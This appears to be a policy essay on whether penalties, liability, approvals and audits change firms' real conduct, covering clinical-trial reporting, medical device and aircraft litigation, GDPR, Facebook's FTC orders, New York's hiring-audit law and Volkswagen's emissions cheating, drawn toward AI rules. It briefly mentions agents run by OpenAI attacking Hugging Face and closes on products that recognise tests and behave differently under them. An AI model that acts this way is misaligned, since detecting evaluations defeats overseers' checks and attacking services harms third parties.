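Universities have put more staff on registering clinical trials and reporting their results without waiting to be fined. Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, repeated a 2016–2017 survey of US academic institutions. By 2023 the median institution had half a full-time post for this work, up from less than a tenth. The share with a written policy on reporting results had risen from 35 to 68 percent. Some of the increase may be due to who responded, since 87 of the 249 institutions in the original survey did not take part again, and those that had neglected this work may have been more likely to drop out.

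This looks like general deterrence, because almost none of these institutions had received a formal notice. But the fine was only one of several pressures. The news outlet STAT had published the names and records of 40 institutions, and a follow-up found large improvements at those institutions. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much academic research, sent more than 300 letters about possible violations, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal money. The fine had some influence even though it was unused. Keyes and colleagues write that administrators mention every annual increase in it to keep their colleagues alert, and that the effect of actually imposing fines is unknown.

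The extra staff cost money, but hiring them is not an investment in making trials less dangerous. *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors regarding unpublished clinical trial* (2026), an explanation of the rules by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that they impose no requirements on how sponsors design or run a trial. A sponsor that runs a trial badly still complies if it posts the results on time.

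Posted trial results can still be useful. DeVito and colleagues cite research showing that results on ClinicalTrials.gov are generally of high quality and often more complete than the journal articles about the same trials. Doctors who see that a drug failed or caused harm can stop prescribing it, though this benefit comes later and depends on somebody reading the results. A law requiring AI developers to report incidents could be useful in the same indirect way, but a high reporting rate would be equally weak evidence that developers had made their systems safer.

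### When a company needs permission to sell

US drug law also contains a much stronger threat. Since 1962 a company has had to show the FDA that a new drug is effective before selling it. The company earns nothing from the drug until the FDA approves it, so the agency doesn't have to discover a violation, prove it and collect a fine. The company therefore pays for large trials and accepts years of delay. Both count as safety investment, since trials can expose a harmful or useless drug before it reaches most patients.

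Zou and colleagues examined whether companies had reported the results of 142 trials that the FDA relied on when it approved 37 drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions between 2005 and 2014. Companies had posted results for only 10 of the 101 trials that were too early to be covered by the 2007 reporting law, and for all 41 that the law covered.

| | Trials before the law applied | Trials after it applied |
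|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 101 | 41 |
| Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov | 64% | 100% |
| Results posted there | 10% | 100% |
| Published in a journal | 90% | 100% |

The companies behind the earlier trials needed FDA approval as much as those behind the later ones, yet they rarely posted their results. The FDA's power over sales evidently did not lead companies to disclose results until the law required it. But the legal duty led to much less reporting where sponsors were not seeking approval, since DeVito and colleagues found results for only 63.8 percent of all the trials due to report. Reporting was complete only where the sponsor had both a clear duty to report and a product that needed the regulator's approval.

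The comparison has weaknesses. Zou and colleagues looked only at approved drugs, and a company whose drug has failed has less reason to please the FDA. Industry funded all 142 of their trials, while about half of the trials DeVito and colleagues counted had sponsors outside industry, which generally reported less. Other pressures were also growing. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to refuse unregistered trials, which helps explain why companies had registered 64 percent of the earlier trials without the new law.

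After the law applied, companies also published all their trials in journals, which it did not require. Before then, trials with positive results were about one and a half times as likely as other trials to be published in a journal. The duty to post results on a public website may have removed the reason for keeping failed trials out of journals, since doing so achieves little once the results are public. The evidence is limited because there were only 41 later trials. Positive trials were still somewhat more likely to be published without a misleading interpretation, but that difference could be due to chance.

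### Studies a company owes after approval

The FDA sometimes approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies, for instance to look for rare side effects. The regulator has the most power before approval, when the company cannot sell the drug until it completes the required studies. After approval, the company is already earning money from the drug, and bad results could only reduce its sales. If firms acted only on the immediate penalty, many would put these further studies off indefinitely.

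Drug sponsors had completed the studies they owed for nearly nine in ten of the approved drugs that came with such obligations, and had published most of the results, according to *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026), a report by the professional society RAPS on research in *JAMA Network Open*. Sponsors comply much less often with the general reporting law, even though posting the results of an old study costs far less than carrying out a new one.

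Two differences may explain it. The FDA knows which studies each company owes, because the obligations date from the drug's approval. TranspariMED says that to enforce the general reporting law, the agency has to search each trial's files to find out whether the law applies. Companies with a drug on the market also expect to deal with the FDA again, when they want to change the label, add a use or sell another drug. Lawsuits by injured patients are a separate threat. Nobody has tested how much each of these matters.

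Completion rates can be high even when studies finish years late. If a study that should take three years takes eight, patients take the drug for five more years before its risks are measured, and the company still counts as having kept its promise. The company may also have negotiated an undemanding study. But running these studies is closer to investing in safety than posting old results is, because the studies can reveal dangers that neither the company nor the FDA knew about when the drug went on sale.

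## Whether liability makes products safer or keeps them off the market

A company that expects lawsuits over a product can make it safer or stop selling it. Either response lowers the damages the company expects to pay, but if it withdraws the product, customers lose the benefits and may turn to something more dangerous. Economists have studied both responses, mostly with American data on medical devices, vaccines and small aircraft.

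Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, reviewed this research and were skeptical that lawsuits help much. Researchers had studied several widely sold products and found no measurable gain in safety from liability for any of them. Polinsky and Shavell argue that this is because customers already avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators already set minimum standards. Lawsuits can still help when customers and regulators both overlook a hazard, such as a lawnmower that throws stones because it lacks a shield. But a court may fail to see the value of the shield for the same reason that customers did. Lawsuits also generate more than a dollar in legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

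### Liability costs and research spending

In a 1993 study of large US manufacturers, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that, within the low to moderate range of liability costs, companies with higher costs spent more on research and development. At the average level in the sample, liability costs raised the ratio of research spending to sales by about 15 percent. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were responding to lawsuits over defective designs.

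The effect turned negative only where liability costs were very high relative to sales. At that point, Viscusi writes in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, a company's best choice is often to withdraw a product or never introduce it. He therefore treats the study as a warning about excessive liability. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, cite the same study as evidence against the common belief that liability discourages innovation. The two readings are compatible, since they stress different levels of liability costs, but they lead to different advice for an industry where nobody knows how high those costs are relative to sales.

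The study compared different companies in the 1980s instead of following the same companies as their liability changed. Viscusi acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate. Companies in fast-moving industries tend to have higher liability costs, possibly because courts distrust unfamiliar technology, so innovation may have caused some of the lawsuits. Research spending is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a new product can introduce new dangers.

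Changes in state law give a cleaner comparison. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. They infer that the threat of lawsuits had made doctors want devices that reduced injuries and that manufacturers had invested to meet this demand, which is a form of general deterrence that works through the customer.

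Viscusi cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that suggests the opposite. They found that states that limited damages or reformed product liability had fewer accidental deaths, not counting motor vehicle deaths, than states that did not. The difference was about 24,000 deaths between 1981 and 2000. But a manufacturer that sells nationwide has little reason to redesign a product because one state changes its law, so the difference probably has more to do with prices, medical care and consumers' behavior than with product design.

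### Mass lawsuits over medical devices

Galasso and Luo (2024) studied what companies do once patients have sued them, using data on 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. For each company, type of device and year, they recorded whether the company had applied to the FDA to sell a new product and whether it was facing a mass lawsuit in federal court. Sixteen of the companies faced such lawsuits, over 28 of the 2,089 types of device. While a lawsuit was active, patients filed an average of more than 900 new claims a year.

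The main comparison is between a company's behavior during a lawsuit and its behavior before and after, allowing for trends across the industry. Without an active lawsuit, companies applied to sell a new product of the affected type in 37 percent of years. During a lawsuit, that share fell by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 40 percent. Companies that had not been sued but sold the same type of device also applied less often, by about 6 percentage points.

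The slowdown did not spread to other types of device, and companies did not patent less. But it lasted as long as the lawsuit, typically about seven years, and applications began to recover only around the second year after it ended. This was true of both short and long lawsuits. If companies had only needed time to develop something safer, applications should have started to recover during the longer lawsuits. Galasso and Luo suggest that companies were waiting for the lawsuit to end, partly because the patients' lawyers might use an improved design as evidence that the old one was defective.

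Something else, such as bad publicity, could have caused both the lawsuits and the drop in new products. Galasso and Luo checked this with two quirks of regulation that affected how often patients sued:

- Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA collected 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database that it did not publish. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but these hidden ones did not.
- In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients could not bring most state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices then became less common.

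Both checks confirm that lawsuits reduce new products, but each implies that a lawsuit lowers the yearly chance of a new product by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The evidence for the direction of the effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 40 percent figure.

To judge whether the new devices were safer, Galasso and Luo counted the problems that manufacturers, hospitals and doctors later reported to the FDA. They did not know how many patients had used each device, so they could not calculate the risk per patient. Instead, they used the share of reports that involved an injury or death rather than a malfunction that hurt nobody. They also searched the titles and summaries of 114,000 patents for words such as "safe" and "failure," and found them in about 6.6 percent of the patents.

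| Compared with the period before the lawsuit | During the lawsuit | After the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problem reports involving injury or death | 21 percentage points lower | 47 percentage points lower |
| Number of reports of injury or death | About 75% lower | About 98% lower |
| Number of all problem reports | About 60% lower | About 92% lower |
| Share of patents related to safety | 1.7 percentage points higher | No clear change |

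The first three rows cover devices that companies applied to sell in each period, and the percentages in the second and third rows are converted from the study's logarithmic estimates. The figures for devices introduced after a lawsuit are very imprecise. The fall in reports of injury or death, for instance, could plausibly be as small as 36 percent.

Each measure has a weakness. The number of reports would fall if doctors used fewer of a company's devices after a lawsuit, even if the devices were no safer. The share of serious reports is less sensitive to sales, but it would fall if doctors stopped using the devices on their sickest patients. The patent measure avoids both problems, but a patent that mentions failure need not make any device safer. Still, all the measures point toward safer designs, and the changes in the reports are large. Patients may nevertheless have lost something,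 because for about seven years they had fewer new devices to choose from and some received older, more dangerous ones.

### How risk travels along a supply chain

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) describes a more damaging case, in which patients sued a company that had supplied a material for a product it had not designed.

Vitek was the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints. In the late 1980s surgeons noticed that its implants were breaking apart, and in 1990 a large number of lawsuits drove the company into bankruptcy. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from it in total. Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), a draft of the same study, counts 651 lawsuits.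 DuPont won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of any permanent implants, including heart valves and pacemakers. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants, did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Many of the others demanded that implant makers cover any legal costs and prove they could afford to.

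Raising the price may not be enough to keep a supplier in the market, as a simple model in the study illustrates. Suppose that the most an implant maker would pay for a unit of material varies evenly from $0 to $1, and that the material costs nothing to produce. Without liability, the supplier earns most by charging $0.50, and half the implant makers buy. If each unit brings $0.50 in expected legal costs, the best price is $0.75 and only a quarter buy. Once the expected legal costs reach $1, no implant maker would pay enough to cover them, so the supplier leaves the market. It gives up little if it earns nearly all its money from other customers, such as carmakers, but the implant makers may be unable to replace the material.

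Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products could themselves have discouraged research. After 1990, companies filed 36 percent fewer implant patents than they would have if the gap between the two types of patents had stayed the same. Patents on polymers did not fall. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. American and foreign companies both risked lawsuits when they sold implants to Americans, so the difference suggests that the loss of suppliers did more harm than implant makers' own fear of liability.

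In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patents recovered gradually, starting four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but this figure does not subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused.

### Vaccines after 1986

Several vaccine makers also left the US market in the 1970s and 1980s as lawsuits increased. Galasso and Luo, citing the economist Amy Finkelstein, suggest that the companies earned too little from vaccines to justify the liability. Unlike DuPont, these companies had designed and made the product that people blamed for their injuries.

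The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 replaced most of these lawsuits with a compensation program. People who believed a covered vaccine had injured them had to apply to the program first, and could receive payment without proving the maker was at fault. A tax on each dose paid for the awards. Dissatisfied applicants could still sue, but in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not argue the vaccine's design was defective.

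After a 1986 American law limited lawsuits against vaccine makers, doctors in the US switched during the 1990s to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects than the one behind many of the lawsuits. This suggests that lawsuits were not the main reason manufacturers improved their designs, but it does not prove that liability was unnecessary. Japan had introduced a vaccine of the newer type in 1981, so much of the research predated the law. The law also required doctors and manufacturers to report certain reactions, and the FDA still had to approve every vaccine, so the effect of limiting liability on safety cannot be separated from the effects of closer monitoring and existing regulation.

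Galasso and Luo's 2019 draft cites Finkelstein's finding that three policies to increase the use of existing vaccines were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new ones. One was the 1986 law, which reduced the threat of lawsuits. The others increased demand, one by recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants and the other by publicly funding flu shots for older people. Vaccine makers evidently invest more when they expect higher profits, but the combined figure does not show how much of the increase came from the reduced threat of lawsuits.

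### Old aircraft and careful pilots

Lawsuits also contributed to the decline of small aircraft manufacturing in the United States. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability expenses rose 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and estimates that the increase cut sales of new aircraft by 90 percent. People kept flying old planes, and the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

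By these estimates, liability made flying more dangerous by keeping new aircraft off the market. The size of the effect depends on how much of the collapse in sales was due to lawsuits, since there was also a deep recession in the early 1980s.

Aircraft makers were especially exposed to lawsuits because planes last for decades, and people could sue over planes built in the 1930s. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most claims against makers of small aircraft once a plane was more than 18 years old. Production then recovered. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the age limit to study what happened to safety. When a plane passed the limit, its probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution.

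Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), a draft that estimates a slightly smaller reduction in accidents of 11 percent, explains the method. They compared planes over and under 18 years old, before and after the law, using a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. The reduction equaled about 8 fewer accidents a year per 10,000 aircraft, from a base of 74. Planes that turned 18 in the years after the law showed nearly the same reduction. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the test as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no effect, so the reduction was not simply a result of planes reaching a certain age.

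This comparison isolates the behavior of owners and pilots because the makers had designed and built the planes long before the law changed in 1994. After the change, owners and pilots could no longer expect the maker to pay for their losses, which gave them more reason to be careful. They retired old planes sooner, and night flying, which had averaged 13 percent of flying hours, fell by about two thirds. Total flying hours did not clearly fall.

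Helland and Tabarrok also examined whether pilots took more precautions on each flight. Their records of precautions came only from planes that had crashed, and careful pilots crash less often, so they looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which could happen to careful and careless pilots alike. Pilots of planes without liability coverage were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Accidents without mechanical failure, which pilots can do more to prevent, also fell notably.

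The study provides little evidence on whether liability makes manufacturers design safer aircraft. Makers of new planes still faced lawsuits for 18 years after selling them, and because companies give less weight to distant costs, the later claims that Congress removed would have had little influence on their designs. The 13.6 percent figure is a result about users, so it does not prove that lawsuits lead manufacturers to make more dangerous products.

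### Which conditions carry over to AI

The medical device lawsuits depended on patients being able to trace their harm to a particular product. They knew which implant they had received, and their lawyers could search the FDA's public reports for other cases of the same problem. Some AI harms can also be traced. Families who sue chatbot makers may have records of the conversations, and the attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was running. But when a criminal uses a downloaded model to write a scam, the victim may never learn which model it was.

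The FDA's hidden database suggests that publishing AI incident reports would make lawsuits more likely. That could strengthen deterrence, but it would also give developers another reason to keep quiet about problems.

Medical device makers also had a long record of past harms. Manufacturers, hospitals and doctors filed 10.7 million public reports of device problems between 1997 and 2020, so companies and their insurers could estimate what a defect might cost. AI developers have a much shorter record, and they would replace their models many times during a seven-year lawsuit. No record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened, and none of these studies shows how companies respond to such a risk.

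Uncertain risk also drove away the polymer suppliers. Galasso and Luo expect the same problem where harms are hard to predict and many of the companies building on a supplier's product are small enough to go bankrupt, and they name AI as a likely example. A developer in DuPont's position might refuse to let small medical companies use its model but keep selling it to everyone else. Patients would then lose some useful products, and the model would be no safer.

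The 1998 exemption for suppliers is a poor guide for AI, however, because frontier developers have much more control over the risk than DuPont had. DuPont sold a general-purpose material and left the design and testing of implants to others. An AI developer decides how to train its model, which dangers to test for and what safeguards to add. A similar exemption for AI developers would remove the threat of liability from the companies best able to prevent many of the harms.

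Users also control part of the risk. A hospital that uses AI to summarize medical records decides whether a doctor checks the summaries, and it may check less if it expects the developer to pay for every mistake. The aircraft study supports leaving some of the cost with customers like the hospital, but not with bystanders, such as people whose data is stolen in a cyberattack, who cannot make the AI system safer or choose another one. Although Polinsky and Shavell have doubts about product liability, they think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers.

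The effect of liability also depends on how much control a developer keeps after release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model at any time, so continuing liability gives it a reason to keep fixing problems. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can do little about their copies, much as Cessna could do little in 1994 about the design of a plane it had sold in 1970. Liability for downloadable models therefore has to influence the developer before release.

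## Whether rules change technology or only its documentation: privacy, hiring software and car emissions

Rules on privacy, hiring software and car exhaust apply as soon as a company puts its technology to use, whereas lawsuits over implants and aircraft begin after someone has been hurt. Outsiders can sometimes check whether a company changed the technology or only the documents about it.

### What the GDPR did to tracking

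Many websites contain trackers, software that records what visitors do, often across several sites. Since May 25, 2018, the GDPR has allowed this only on certain legal grounds, such as the visitor's consent. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 website publishers from May 2017 to December 2019. They compared the change in tracking at European publishers with the change at publishers outside the EU, a method called difference-in-differences. Tracking grew in both groups, but less in Europe. By this comparison, European publishers had about four fewer trackers each than they would have had without the law, a reduction of 14.79 percent.

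The reduction was greatest among trackers that collect and share personal data, the law's main target. The number of advertising trackers changed little, and the number of analytics trackers, which measure how people use a site, fell only slightly. Rewriting a privacy policy doesn't remove any trackers, so the law did change technology, though modestly. Earlier research had found a drop in the first three months and then a rebound, but Miller and colleagues found that part of the effect lasted at least a year and a half.

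The estimate may be too low, because publishers outside Europe also have to obey the GDPR when they handle European visitors' data. Some of them probably removed trackers too, which would make the two groups look more alike. But a count of trackers doesn't show how much data the remaining ones collect.

Some developers responded by leaving the market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and find that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimate that the law will eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third, not counting any gains in privacy. European apps did become less intrusive, according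 to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary of the study by its publisher, the economic research organization NBER.

Consent banners are closer to paper compliance. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading banner services. Only 11.8 percent met minimum conditions drawn from European law, such as making it as easy to refuse tracking as to accept it. In a small experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A website could therefore record more consent by changing its banner, without changing its tracking.

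Google changed its cookie banner after a regulator objected specifically to its design. At the end of 2021 the French data protection authority fined Google €150 million because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. It gave Google three months to fix this, after which it would charge €100,000 for each day of delay. In April 2022 Google announced a "reject all" button for users across Europe. The authority acted under cookie rules that are separate from the GDPR but rely on its definition of consent. Anyone with a browser could see whether Google had complied.

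National authorities enforce the GDPR largely by following up complaints and selecting cases to investigate, so most websites can go for years without an inspection. The maximum fine was the same for every kind of tracker, so it cannot explain why publishers removed some kinds and kept others. The cost of complying probably explains more, since publishers earn money from advertising trackers. Google's banner suggests that a company will give up something valuable when a regulator checks one visible feature and sets a deadline.

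### Facebook's two settlements

In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had promised users privacy and then repeatedly made their information public. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally could not impose one for a first offense of this kind. The settlement's 20-year order required Facebook to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings. Facebook also had to run a privacy program and submit to outside assessments every two years, as Google did under its own 2011 order. Each violation of the order could cost Facebook $16,000 per day.

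The FTC later alleged that Facebook was misleading users again within months. Apps could collect data about the friends of the people who installed them. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a warning about this from its privacy page, but the sharing continued. A researcher obtained data on as many as 87 million people through an app that about 270,000 had installed, and he passed data on to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this in December 2015. The accounting firm PwC nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017.

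In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year, and to accept a stricter order.

| | 2011 settlement | 2019 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | $5 billion |
| Outside assessor's evidence | No ban on relying mainly on management's statements | The assessor must gather, sample and test evidence independently |
| New products | Covered by a general privacy program | A written privacy review before each launch |
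| Chief executive | No personal duty | Must certify compliance every quarter, with personal penalties for false statements |
| Data incidents | No general duty to tell the FTC | Must report any that affect 500 or more users within 30 days |

Facebook, now called Meta, says it has put more than $8 billion into its privacy program since 2019 and increased the staff working mainly on privacy from a few hundred to more than 3,000. These self-reported figures measure effort rather than results. The company also visibly changed its technology in 2021, when it shut down Facebook's face recognition system and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. The 2019 order restricted how it could use face recognition, but it had also just paid $650 million to settle a face recognition lawsuit under an Illinois law.

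The new assessor was harder to satisfy. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy program, and proposed to stop the company from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta disputed the accusations. PwC had reviewed the company just as often under the earlier order, so the frequency of reviews cannot explain the difference, but the evidence the assessor had to collect had changed.

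Facebook's settlement with the FTC combined a $5 billion payment with new terms, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The payment alone may not have worried investors much, since Facebook's shares rose when news of it broke. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it let the company keep collecting data for targeted advertising. Facebook could therefore build a much larger privacy department without giving up the business that created most of the risk.

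### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City tried to make outside testing routine. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

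The audit compares how often a tool favors people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.8. US agencies that enforce discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. But a rejected applicant might use the published figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

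Five months after enforcement began, *Null Compliance* (2024) reported that only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. For the study, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job postings as an applicant might. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results are less informative about lower-paid work. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

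A search of more employers also found few audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had audits they could find, although more than 98 percent use software to manage job applications, according to an industry report. The law may not cover much of that software, so the gap does not show how many companies broke the law.

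### How silence passes for compliance

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same program to score applicants. One gives the score 60 percent of the weight and an interview 40 percent, and the other does the reverse. Only the first needs an audit, and outsiders can't see how much weight either employer gives the score.

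Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* uses its title as the name for this uncertainty. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but used them elsewhere. That is a change in technology, but whether it made hiring fairer depends on how well people make the decisions without the tool.

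Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. At $1,500 a day, a year of violations costs at most $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Several auditors interviewed for a related study said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. In the audits the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. The interviewed auditors, by contrast, thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger collection, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. A single audit can contain dozens of ratios, so the results from the two collections are closer than they seem. Neither collection shows what the unpublished audits contain.

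Publication did not guarantee a meaningful test either. About 16 percent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some cases the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Missing data can hide a large disparity. Suppose a tool advances half of all men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. If it also rejected 50 applicants of unknown sex who were all women, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30 percent, and the ratio would be 0.6. Under extreme assumptions like this one, 70 percent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28 percent if the applicants with missing data resembled the others.

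The city did little to check any of this. New York State's comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same material, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). All 32 companies had already published something, so an employer that had published nothing was at less risk from the department's check than one that had tried to comply.

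The department otherwise waited for complaints, and few came. Applicants who don't know that a program rejected them have little reason to complain. Three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

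The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including closer reviews of published audits and demonstrations of the tools, but declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. According to *Null Compliance*, the department has no power to investigate on its own initiative. But Timko and Schmidt, who work for a company that sells bias audits, report that the comptroller believes the law allows it to do so.

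Small fines probably contributed to the poor results. But larger fines would also have given employers more reason to decide that the law did not cover them, and the city had no routine way to challenge that decision. The results could now change without any new penalty. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) warned the firm's clients that the department had more money and staff, a new analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who had previously led consumer protection at the FTC. It also advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. If many more employers publish audits in the next few years while the fines stay the same, the low likelihood of a check will be a better explanation for the earlier poor results than the size of the fines.

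### How Volkswagen passed the test

Unlike New York's law, car emissions rules set a numerical limit and made testing compulsory. To sell a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that the car met a limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. The test took place in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. Manufacturers ran most of these tests themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated some of them.

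Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to detect an emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test. On the road it turned them down, which saved fuel and reduced wear on the equipment but raised emissions to as much as 40 times the legal limit. The company sold more than half a million such cars in the United States from 2009 to 2015, out of about 11 million worldwide.

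The discovery came from tests meant to measure how clean diesel cars sold in the United States were in ordinary driving, not to find fraud. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had researchers at West Virginia University drive three of these cars with measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory of California's air regulator.

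Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. When California tested the updated cars in 2015, emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception that September, after California and the EPA had refused to approve its diesels for the next model year. Like a drug company with a new drug, it could not sell the new cars until regulators approved them.

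Throughout, the EPA could seek a fine of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars it first identified. Volkswagen also had a public warning, since seven makers of truck engines had paid $83.4 million in penalties over similar software in 1998. If keeping the controls fully on would have cost $300 per car, an invented figure, Volkswagen could still have expected to save money by cheating if it thought its chance of paying the full fine was below 0.8 percent. Its managers may also have expected a fine far below the maximum. In either case, repeating the laboratory test would not have raised their chance of being caught.

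### What carmakers did afterwards

The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, repairs, repurchased cars and other expenses. The company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017 and accepted an independent monitor for three years. It stopped selling diesel cars in the United States and agreed in its settlement to spend $2 billion on charging stations and other support for electric cars.

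Rivals' cars had similar problems. In 2016 the British government tested popular diesels and found that the newest models emitted, on average, about six times the laboratory limit on the road, though it found no other manufacturer using Volkswagen's method of detecting the test. Several manufacturers had programmed their cars to reduce emissions controls in cool weather. They said this protected the engine, a reason European law accepted in some circumstances. Fiat Chrysler later settled US claims over undisclosed emissions software for about $800 million, and Daimler did so for about $1.5 billion.

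Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had also agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for the agreement. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement.

From September 2017, Europe required new car models to meet an emissions limit on public roads as well as in the laboratory. The road limit was initially 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly to allow for measurement error, and later became stricter. Roadside measurements have since shown much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels that passed the road test, including those made by manufacturers that no authority had punished. Officials had begun work on the road test before the Volkswagen scandal, so the company's punishment cannot explain all of the improvement, although the publicity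 made it harder for governments to delay the test.

### Tests that a company can recognize

A company that can tell when its product is being tested can make it behave differently during the test than in normal use. A larger fine for failing gives the company more reason to pass the test, but no more reason to be careful in normal use. Volkswagen faced possible fines many thousands of times larger than those in New York, and for six years it too avoided paying them. The penalty began to matter when someone measured the cars' emissions in normal use.

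Outside measurement works best when the company doesn't choose when it is tested, supply the evidence or decide whether the rule covers it. The findings also have to lead to consequences. The West Virginia results appeared in May 2014, but Volkswagen kept selling the cars for more than a year, until regulators used their power to withhold approval.

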